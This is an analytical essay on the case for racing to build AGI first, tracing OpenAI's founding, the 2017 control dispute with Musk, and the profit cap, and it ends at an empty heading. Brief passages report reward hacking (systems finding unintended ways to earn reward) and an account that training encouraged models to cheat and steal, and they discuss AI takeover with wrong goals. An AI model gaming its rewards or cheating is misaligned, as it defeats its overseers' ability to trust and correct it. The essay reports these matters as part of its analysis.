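# Racing to decide whose values advanced AI embodies

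## The argument for building AGI first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) require it to match the most competent humans in every cognitive field. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few maintain that it already exists. Several frontier companies (those building the most capable current systems) say that AGI could be extremely dangerous and that they intend to build it anyway, early or before anyone else. Their stated reason is that AGI is coming whatever they do, and that the world will fare better if a careful or well-meaning developer builds it before a worse one does.

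Sam Altman made a version of this argument in a 2015 email to Elon Musk, before the two helped found OpenAI. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes it today in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and priorities it wants Claude to have. The company calls its work "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

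### The four premises

Written out from the developer's point of view, the argument needs four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not we do.
2. Whoever builds it first shapes what it does.
3. We would shape it better than the likely alternative.
4. Our entry improves the odds of a good outcome more than it adds danger.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is among those who treat the arrival of powerful AI as certain. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (natezsharpe) argues instead that societies have sometimes declined to deploy dangerous technologies and could do so again, by pausing frontier work and moving the money into narrower tools and defensive systems.

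The argument that "someone will build it anyway" works only if someone else would build AGI about as soon. If one developer's withdrawal would delay AGI by five years, safety researchers and legislators would have those five years to work in. The developers themselves think the pace can be changed. In a September 2026 essay quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. But he also argued that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. So people who want to slow down still accept a weaker form of the premise, that AGI will be built eventually but can be delayed.

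Governments have their own version of the argument, based on national self-interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, a nation's security depends on who controls it, and some other actor is racing or likely to race. A company that claims to race for everybody's sake must also show that its own victory would be better for the world.

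That burden falls on the premise that the developer would shape AGI better than the alternative. Amodei told CNN that Anthropic was a "most responsible player", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. He may be right, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists people's tendency to see themselves as good, and to frame their decisions as the right thing to do, among the pressures that drive AI development. It cites Kunda's 1990 work on motivated reasoning, which concerns people in general and so gives grounds only for suspicion. A plainer problem is that any developer can claim the premise for itself. If companies A and B each think the other would do worse, both can enter the race with a clear conscience, but at least one of them is wrong. The comparison is also easy to rig, because a newcomer naturally compares itself with the worst company in the field,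 when the relevant alternative is whoever would lead in its absence. If that company is also careful, displacing it does the world little good.

Anthropic has acknowledged from early on that entering the race adds danger. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it wrote that it must make every effort to avoid a scenario in which safety-motivated research speeds up the deployment of dangerous technologies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to take the worry seriously. Participants in a race chose between Safe and Unsafe development. An Unsafe move earned more immediately and carried the player further along, but it raised that player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind pushed people towards the Unsafe option, and a new competitor gives the existing ones someone to fall behind. The setting is artificial,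 but the result probably looks too mild in one respect, because the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas most of the harm from an AGI disaster would fall on people outside the company.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the tradeoff between better odds of winning and added danger. Suppose a developer scores a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 0.6. If it stays out of the race, there is a 10% chance of disaster and the rival otherwise wins safely, so the expected score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If it enters, it has an even chance of winning, so a race that ends safely has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Entering therefore gives a higher expected score than staying out if the chance of disaster is below 32.5%, since 0.675 × 0.8 = 0.54.

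If the developer instead rates the rival's victory at 0.9, staying out scores 0.81 and a race with no danger scores 0.95, so entering is worse than staying out once the danger passes roughly 15%. The danger the developer will accept has fallen by more than half only because it thinks better of its rival, since it knows the same about the technology in both cases. In models of AI races, dislike of a rival is called "enmity". The calculation leaves out the developer's claim to be safer than the rival, which, if true, would strengthen the case for entering.

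### Safety, control and values

Developers who make the argument often speak of "safe and beneficial" AI as a single goal, though it combines three. Safety here means avoiding disaster, whoever wins the race. Control is the power to decide what an AI system is used for and who may change it. A system's values are the aims, priorities and limits it acts on, whoever is giving it orders.

Suppose a company finishes an AGI one month ahead of its nearest rival. If it wants only safety, and the rival has the better safety team, it should hand over everything it has to the rival, whatever the rival plans to do next. If it wants only control, it will build a system that obeys its owner's every instruction, and it can decide later what to instruct. If it cares only about values, it will train its ideals into the system and then give up control of it, perhaps after preventing anyone, including the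 company, from changing the system later.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* sorts worries about an AI dictatorship by who the dictator would be: a person or company, a government, or the AI itself. Alignment research, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend, directly addresses the last worry but does much less about the other two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point. They list five routes to catastrophe, and technical alignment by itself closes only one, takeover by an AI with the wrong goals. A small group could still use a perfectly obedient AGI to dominate everyone else, for instance. If anything, successful alignment makes control of AGI more worth fighting over, because the system would reliably do what its controllers want.

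Anthropic's ranking shows how a company can treat the aims as separate and still want all of them. For now, the company asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over acting ethically in general. It does so because training is imperfect, so a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values, and people need to be able to notice and correct this. Human oversight is therefore a safeguard in case the attempt to instil good values fails. Anthropic adds that oversight in this sense does not mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic.

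People disagree about how long humans should keep control of AI as insurance. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported in November that, according to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover", and Altman said he wants people to keep agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it. The accounts from inside Anthropic are anonymous and its public critics are competitors, so this is weak evidence about what the company wants. It is better evidence that giving AI good values and keeping humans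 in control are separate aims, since someone who trusts a system's values enough can give up control of it. Insisting on human control also leaves open which humans should have it and what they should use it for.

### What the winner gets

The financial part of the prize is easy to share. The winner can divide the money afterwards in any proportion, whether among investors, a charity, defeated rivals or everyone alive, and each share is worth having.

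Control is harder to divide. A board can give several groups a vote, but every vote one group gains weakens the others, and on a yes-or-no question somebody loses. Values are harder still to divide, because a system either helps a government censor its citizens or refuses, and partial help would not satisfy both the censor and the dissident. Groups can compromise on a system's values, and treaties can reserve certain decisions to certain people, but mostly one side's gain is the other's loss.

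Company law can already separate control from money, and Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows that somebody apparently thought this worth doing. The seven co-founders hold a single special share through their own company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, leaving all public investors together with 49.9%. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the share has no economic rights. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, but giving that equity away would not reduce the special share's votes. The founders' control is still limited, because a separate trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, and voting power over a company does not by itself give them a say over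 AGI.

So a developer who wants no money at all may still race. Even an offer of all of a rival's profits would not remove the reason to race, because the developer fears a world in which the rival's system runs on the rival's terms. The same goes for states. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), written by people who run role-playing exercises about AI races, reports that strong safety efforts frequently came to nothing at the end of the game because states that were behind started a conflict to stop an adversary from locking in its values. This is the organisers' impression from years of play, and the players were not governments. Still, the players fought over whose values would prevail even after they had made the technology safer. The organisers, who live in the United Kingdom and the United States, also say they grew more accepting of a Chinese victory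 over the years, especially where an agreement secured the autonomy of Western states. That suggests control is somewhat easier to divide than it first looks, if each side can keep its authority at home.

This argument assumes that coming first is decisive, which it may not be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may improve in many small steps, so a system at step 30 might dominate rivals at step 15 but not those at step 29. Leads are also hard to protect from theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged in 2025 that AI companies generally reached level two or three on a five-level security scale, while stopping the best-equipped state thieves takes level five.

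Much of the argument for building AGI first depends on how far ahead the winner would be, because the size of the lead affects what the winner gains as well as the odds of winning. In the comments on *agi deployment as an act of aggression*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader objects that if Google built an AGI that did only what Google wanted, someone else could sell one that did whatever the customer wanted, and customers would buy that. If so, a first builder with a small lead would shape its own product and not much else, and different buyers could have AGIs with different values. The objection assumes there is a second seller, but with a decisive lead there would be none.

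### How values get into a system

Developers put values into a system mainly through training. A model first learns human concepts and habits of reasoning from an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. Its developers can then train it on examples of the conduct they want. They also write down rules or principles. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgment to imposing strict rules, because rules fail to anticipate every situation. It accepts that judgment is less predictable, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Developers also rely heavily on feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In a method Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, a model does part of the rating, guided by written principles.

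None of these methods lets a developer specify a value and know that the system has adopted it. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways training goes wrong. First, the reward only approximates what the designers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Second, many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, so a developer who sees that behaviour still does not know why the system is doing it. According to Știrile ProTV's *Șeful Anthropic avertizează asupra riscurilor IA*, Amodei told CNN in September 2026 that training had mistakenly included conditions that encouraged models to cheat and steal, and that developers were now going back to filter them out.

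If alignment fails outright, the first builder doesn't get to shape AGI. Anthropic's 2023 statement allows for a pessimistic scenario in which people cannot control a system more capable than they are, or dictate its values, and in which nobody should build one. In that scenario it doesn't matter who finishes first, because a careful company's AGI and a careless company's AGI would both pursue goals that their builders hadn't chosen. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) applies this objection to states in particular, arguing that they race on the unstated assumption that AGI will stay under its developer's control, and that it probably won't.

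The argument is harder to assess if attempts at alignment only sometimes succeed. A careful developer might be, say, twice as likely as a rival to get its intended values into the system. That would be a good reason to prefer it, but the reason would be its skill at alignment rather than the merit of its values. A rival with objectionable politics and better engineers could therefore have a stronger claim to build AGI first.

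The history so far tests different parts of the argument. OpenAI's founding and its founders' dispute in 2017 test whether people who share a fear of disaster can also agree on who should hold control. OpenAI's cap on investors' profits and the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by AI firms to give away a large share of any extremely large profits, test whether dividing the money weakens the motive to race. Anthropic tests whether a careful entrant adds more safety than danger. Grok (from Musk's company xAI), Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek test whether makers' values end up in their systems. The contest between the United States and China raises the same questions about states instead of companies.

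## OpenAI's founding and the 2017 dispute over who would control AGI

Altman emailed Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in start-ups, and Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX. Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at YC, with the technology belonging to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

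In the email, Altman states his premise that someone will build AGI regardless, but mostly takes the rest of his argument for granted. He doesn't explain why it would be bad for Google to win, or ask whether a second serious project would make the race more dangerous, though he does promise to support regulation. The note was short, and he may have thought the answers were obvious to Musk.

The public can read this exchange because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the court file, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines court documents with emails that OpenAI published in its defence. Both sides picked what helped them, and redactions hide some passages. The texts are probably genuine, since the most important email of 2017 appears in almost the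 same words in the court file and in OpenAI's own post. They are good evidence of who proposed what and when, but weaker evidence of motive, because the writers were describing themselves to people whose money or talent they wanted. Also missing are the phone calls that several of the emails end by arranging. The trial did not settle who was right about the founding. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and that the judge accepted its verdict.

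### The founding plan

Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June 2015. The project would aim to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman.

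Under the plan, researchers would get a competitive salary and shares in YC's start-ups. They could still become rich, but their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Altman thought this would reduce their conflict of interest. A researcher whose fortune depended on releasing an AGI would have a reason to release it too early.

Nothing comparable limited the five people at the top. They would have no obvious financial stake in AGI, but they would decide what it was for whenever that was disputed, which is when control matters most. Five people is much better than one, but it is still an odd way to bring about a distributed future. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

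By November the plan had changed to a board of Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher then at Google, with two outsiders to join later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk objected to paying researchers in YC stock, which he thought confused their incentives, and suggested that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. The group still launched OpenAI as a nonprofit on 11 December.

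Musk also wanted to announce $1 billion of funding, to avoid looking hopeless beside Google or Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others didn't. By OpenAI's account, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. With the full $1 billion, it might not have needed to bargain over control in 2017.

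The founders were confident that they were the better people to win. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. He told Musk that the team felt great and that DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk told the new staff that rival organisations outgunned them by a ridiculous margin, "but we have right on our side". Both men were trying to rally a small team, so their messages are a poor guide to what they would have said under questioning. But the whole case for entering the race depended on this comparison with DeepMind, and neither man gave evidence for it in his message.

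### Why they feared Google

Musk gave a reason in court eleven years later. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that his fears took shape at a 2015 meeting with Google co-founder Larry Page. Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk thought Page wasn't taking the risks seriously, and Page, by this account, called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over future digital life-forms. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that remark.

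This account is Musk's own memory of a private conversation, and he gave it as a plaintiff who wanted the jury to believe that OpenAI had a charitable purpose from the start. OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes" over a lost power struggle. If Musk's account is right, though, the quarrel was about values, and better engineering wouldn't have resolved it. Someone who thinks digital minds matter as much as people might accept a future in which they replace us, while someone who disagrees would see that future as a disaster even if the AI had done exactly what its makers intended.

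Musk described the fear differently in his emails at the time. In February 2016, Greg Brockman, the co-founder who was running recruitment, asked him how much to offer new researchers, and Musk told him to go higher. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He didn't explain why he thought DeepMind held this philosophy, or whether the "one mind" would be a machine or the person who commanded it. By 2017 the founders were talking about the possibility that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, might create an "AGI dictatorship", which suggests that they mainly feared a person or company in control.

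DeepMind's founders were also motivated by safety. Shane Legg, one of the three, said publicly in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology and a ban on its military use. They too worried about what a powerful owner might do with AGI, and wanted a small group to act as a check on that owner's hardest decisions. Altman's panel of five was a similar idea. Google would own DeepMind's work, while a foundation would own OpenAI's. That is a fair reason to prefer OpenAI, but it does not show that DeepMind wanted to rule the world.

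The fear still had practical effects. Three days before the email about pay, Musk had written that DeepMind's chance of success probably passed 10% within two or three years, and that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That advice is reasonable for a company competing for customers but worse in a race where hurrying is dangerous, because two laboratories that each overestimate the other will both hurry more than the real gap warrants. In the race experiment described earlier, falling behind pushed participants towards unsafe development, and wrongly believing they were behind would presumably have the same effect.

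OpenAI's recruiting also worsened relations. In pre-trial testimony from September 2025, described in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said that poaching people from DeepMind had caused a falling-out. So at least part of the hostility between the camps had an ordinary commercial cause and came after OpenAI had decided to compete.

### How open OpenAI meant to be

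OpenAI was supposed to be different because it would share its technology with everyone, so that nobody could use it to rule everyone else. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, someone wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety, that there were good arguments that it was very dangerous, and that it might increase the risk to the world. The *OpenAI Email Archives* redact the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies him as Hassabis.

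Hassabis ran the laboratory that OpenAI had set out to beat, so he had an interest in discouraging it. Sutskever nonetheless accepted the main point within the hour. He summarised the worry about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities rise very quickly. If that happens and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that it would make sense "to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to AGI. To him, the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

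The exchange hurts Musk's later complaint that OpenAI abandoned open-source technology, and this is presumably why OpenAI published it. (It hurts less than OpenAI might like. He was agreeing to withhold dangerous science near the end of the race, which is different from agreeing to keep products secret because they sell.)

It also took away the founders' main answer to the problem of control. Brockman drafted a reply to *Wired* that March, arguing that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. But he also wrote that OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology while still giving away "all the benefits" of its research. The two statements are consistent only while OpenAI has nothing dangerous to hold back. Once it does, the public may receive cheap medicines and a share of the profits, but OpenAI alone has the powerful system, and somebody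 there has to decide how to use it.

### Money as a reason to bargain over control

In 2017 the founders learned how expensive the race would be when their main project, a program that played the video game Dota 2, needed far more computing power than they had expected. In July, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors (the chips used to train AI models) to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, and that with enough funding OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

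Sutskever wrote in an email that, to be in the business of building safe AGI, OpenAI needed to have the best results each year, buy more processors, hire more people and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". None of these is safety research, though a progress report at the end of the email mentions work on inputs designed to fool AI systems. He seems to have assumed that safe AGI mostly required the right people to be far enough ahead.

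A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this was perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely, and outlined a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2018 and then to a government project at an unspecified date. Altman had proposed OpenAI so that Google wouldn't be first to develop AGI. Now Musk and Brockman were also worried about China, and they again saw growth as the answer.

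None of them seems to have opposed a for-profit company at this stage. According to Brockman's message about a meeting on 13 July, Musk said a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be anymore, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat top players at one-on-one Dota. Musk wrote that night that the win was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

The founders now needed money to compete, in addition to any they might make by winning. Even a founder who cared nothing for personal wealth would have had to raise billions of dollars, and whoever supplied the money could ask for control in return.

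### What each side asked for

Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, talked to Brockman and Sutskever over the last weekend of August. On 28 August she sent Musk a summary organised around seven unanswered questions about time, money and control. The co-founders were flexible on most of them. Brockman leaned towards an equal split of the shares, but Zilis thought he could be persuaded otherwise, and that he and Sutskever would each settle for a stake somewhat larger than a tenth of Musk's. They could also accept Musk having near-full control at first, if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company.

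Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would hold absolute control of AGI. In practice, this meant a guarantee that power over the company would be spread out after the first two or three years, whatever happened to the co-founders in the meantime.

The expected timeline explains why one person could be allowed to control the company trying to build AGI, but not AGI itself. In July, Sutskever had guessed that the necessary computing power was at least four years away, and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments with it. On that forecast, Musk's control would end well before AGI existed. The arrangement depended on the forecast being roughly right and on Musk giving up power when the time came.

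Musk answered seven minutes later, "This is very annoying." He asked Zilis to encourage the two men to go and start a company and said he'd had enough, but the talks continued.

By early September, Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares. The figure comes from a text message between Brockman and Zilis. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes the message to Zilis, while the *OpenAI Email Archives* attribute it to Brockman. In the same conversation, one of them asked what power a percentage of shares would bring if all the power rested with the board and Musk had only a quarter of the seats. Under those terms, he could have owned most of the company and still been outvoted on every board decision.

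Musk described the board he had in mind in an email of 13 September. He and the other early investors, among whom he would have a large majority, could appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have three seats. The board would then grow to twelve directors, or more likely sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", he wrote, "but this will change quickly". On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, the least he was comfortable with. He and the three co-founders would together hold seven seats, short of a majority. He added that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was truly against them, they should probably lose.

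The email's terms would let Musk keep control for as long as he liked, although the offer looks reasonable at first. He would put up much of the money, run things at the start, and then become one of many directors. But each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an appointment. If the board began with Musk's four appointees and the co-founders' three, he would have a majority of four to three, and two of his appointees could preserve it by voting against every candidate. The same rule would protect his directors from removal.

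Musk sketched this late at night, writing that he was "super tired," and may not have noticed what the rule allowed. Lawyers might have fixed the rule. Musk also argued that boards of good, smart people almost never come down to a single vote. That is probably true of most companies, but it is less reassuring for a board that might decide the fate of the world.

Two days later Musk's wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Musk's reasons for wanting control are harder to establish. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) claims that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars, and that he needed full control because lacking it had hurt him in the past. It also claims that he surprised the others by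 talking about his children controlling AGI. Altman repeated this last claim under oath. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes him as saying that when the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control when he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children".

All of this comes from Musk's opponents, and Altman was recalling a remark from nearly nine years earlier. If the Mars story is true, Musk wanted the money for a cause he valued, so a smaller share of the profits would have frustrated one of his ideals as well as cost him money. Although money can be divided, people who have plans for it may not see it as divisible.

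### The "Honest Thoughts" email

The co-founders came close to accepting, and on 19 September they were considering a final commitment. The next day, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman, about several concerns the two had been afraid to raise.

They wrote to Musk that they were happy to "give up on the equity, personal control, make ourselves easily firable", but could not accept a structure that gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they had concluded from the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. As an example, they cited his insistence on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he also said he hated the role.

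They then applied the argument for founding OpenAI to Musk himself. OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they argued that it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. If the danger is that one person might hold that much power, it remains whoever that person is, so the argument doesn't depend on Musk being a bad man, or even a worse one than Hassabis. Musk himself had written in April 2016 that the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why the founders had created OpenAI.

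Musk had evidently already responded to this worry, because the email disputes his claim that the co-founders' greatest power was their ability to leave. That ability is a real check on a company's owner while the company depends on a few rare researchers, since without them the owner would have little more than expensive computers. Sutskever and Brockman answered that once the company was truly on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". They don't explain why, but one reason is that an AGI could by definition do most intellectual work, including theirs, so the threat to resign would lose its force at about the time someone might need to use it.

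Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up the money altogether but refused to give one person control. They lost nothing by offering, since Musk never accepted and OpenAI later set up a company that gave employees equity. They also didn't describe the better structure they had in mind, writing only that "we can create some other structure". Still, if they had mainly wanted money, it would have been simplest to sign. Musk was their richest backer, they believed that working with him gave them their best chance of success, and their shares would have been worth more if he was right about how to win.

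In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return two or three years away drive their decisions. They wrote, "We thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They also blamed a failure of imagination, saying they had hardly considered what success would mean because taking it seriously had seemed so hubristic. They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

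The admission deserves more weight than the email's statements of principle because people rarely invent embarrassing things about themselves in the middle of a negotiation. It also complicates the idea that money can't settle a fight over control. For several weeks money more or less did, because a good enough share of the profits stopped two people who say they cared a great deal about who controlled AGI from pressing the question. It was still unresolved when they returned to it.

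They trusted Altman only somewhat more than Musk. They credited him with standing his ground on long-term control when they were ready to ignore the issue. But he had also wanted to be chief executive, his stated reasons had changed, and they didn't understand what was driving him. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" A rule that no single person should hold absolute control of AGI would have to apply to Altman too.

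Musk replied nine minutes after the email arrived: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. Within the hour he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer.

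Musk never answered the point about dictatorship, at least in writing. He complained about loyalty, and he had grounds to, because he had donated tens of millions of dollars to a nonprofit whose leaders were now discussing what they would own in a company. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

### From the breakdown to Musk's exit

According to OpenAI's 2026 post, Musk wanted the co-founders to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for a time, but they never agreed. Brockman wrote in his private notes on 6 November 2017, "The true answer is that we want him out." The co-founders' first choice was a for-profit company with an appropriate control structure, followed by a well-funded nonprofit, and then quitting to do their own thing.

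In the lawsuit, Musk's lawyers quoted a note in which Brockman wrote that converting to a for-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI, which says that nobody lied to Musk, published more of the entry to show that Brockman was reasoning about what he ought not to do. The fuller text helps OpenAI on that point, but it doesn't remove the most damaging line, in which Brockman wrote that they couldn't claim to be committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Musk's lawyer said the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial confirmed substantial evidence of false assurances.

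Brockman's most telling note on the question of control was that they would have preferred the for-profit company, "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla". Musk had by then begun to argue that OpenAI should merge into Tesla, which OpenAI says would have brought an immediate billion-dollar budget. They preferred a poorer organisation to a richer one that Musk would run. The notes were private, so Brockman wasn't trying to impress an investor. He also enjoyed what he called "this great position of power" and worried that it could go away very quickly, so the people who objected to Musk's control had some of their own to protect.

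On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, far more than anyone else. Within the hour Musk wrote to the co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". He named two paths, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and suggested perhaps doing both. OpenAI's timeline summarises this email, a little unfairly, as certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla". Musk didn't call Tesla the only path with any hope until the next day, after a longer message from Karpathy, and even then he thought the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small.

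In his longer message, Karpathy objected to OpenAI's whole strategy. He wrote that a laboratory that can't seriously compete with Google but publishes its research might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a much larger scale. Hassabis had warned that openness could help reckless actors, and Karpathy argued that it would also help the leader, Google, which OpenAI existed to restrain. Such a laboratory speeds up the race without improving its own chance of winning, which is close to the worst outcome under the argument for building first.

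Brockman answered Musk that night with a plan for a major expansion, from about 100 people at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later, with custom hardware and a massive data centre. He also wrote that OpenAI should put more effort into safety, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He thought it should convey a "better red than dead" outlook and not be willing to destroy the world "in a down-to-the-wire race". "Better red than dead" is a Cold War slogan meaning that living under communism would be better than dying in a nuclear war. Applied to AGI, it means that a developer should let its rival win rather than accept a serious risk of disaster.

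Musk had described a Google victory as irrelevance for everyone else, and a person who sees losing that way will accept a lot of danger to avoid it. Brockman's line puts a limit on this. But it was partly advice about reputation, since it appears under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, and he wrote that they needed to communicate the outlook. In the same email, he wrote that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, in broad strokes, within three years. Someone who believes that can race with a clear conscience, because they never expect to have to stop.

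Musk left the board in February 2018. By OpenAI's account, he told the staff at a farewell meeting that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, which he believed was the only company that could raise enough money. Within weeks Altman was sounding out companies about investments with a capped return. In December Musk wrote that, without a dramatic change, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He was wrong, and in 2023 he started xAI to compete with OpenAI. Google, which Altman had wanted to keep from developing AGI first, then had two more rivals, one run by Altman and the other by Musk. Sutskever and Brockman had been unwilling to trust either man with sole control.

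## OpenAI's profit cap and its promise to stop competing

After Musk left, OpenAI still needed billions of dollars, and it had to raise the money without giving an investor the power it had refused him. On 11 March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a new company that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could earn a return only up to a fixed limit. Anything beyond that limit belonged to the original nonprofit, whose board controlled OpenAI LP. The investors included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn.

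First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI negotiated the limit separately with each investor and expected later limits to be lower. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post correcting the belief that everyone's limit was 100, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Microsoft's limit is less certain. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) puts it at 100 times the company's initial $1 billion investment, but Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft wasn't in the first round and that later investors would have different caps.

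On paper, OpenAI's investors got little control in return for their money. Each signed an agreement that the company's duty to its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft got no board seat, and its deal to sell OpenAI's technology excluded AGI.

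### What the cap changed

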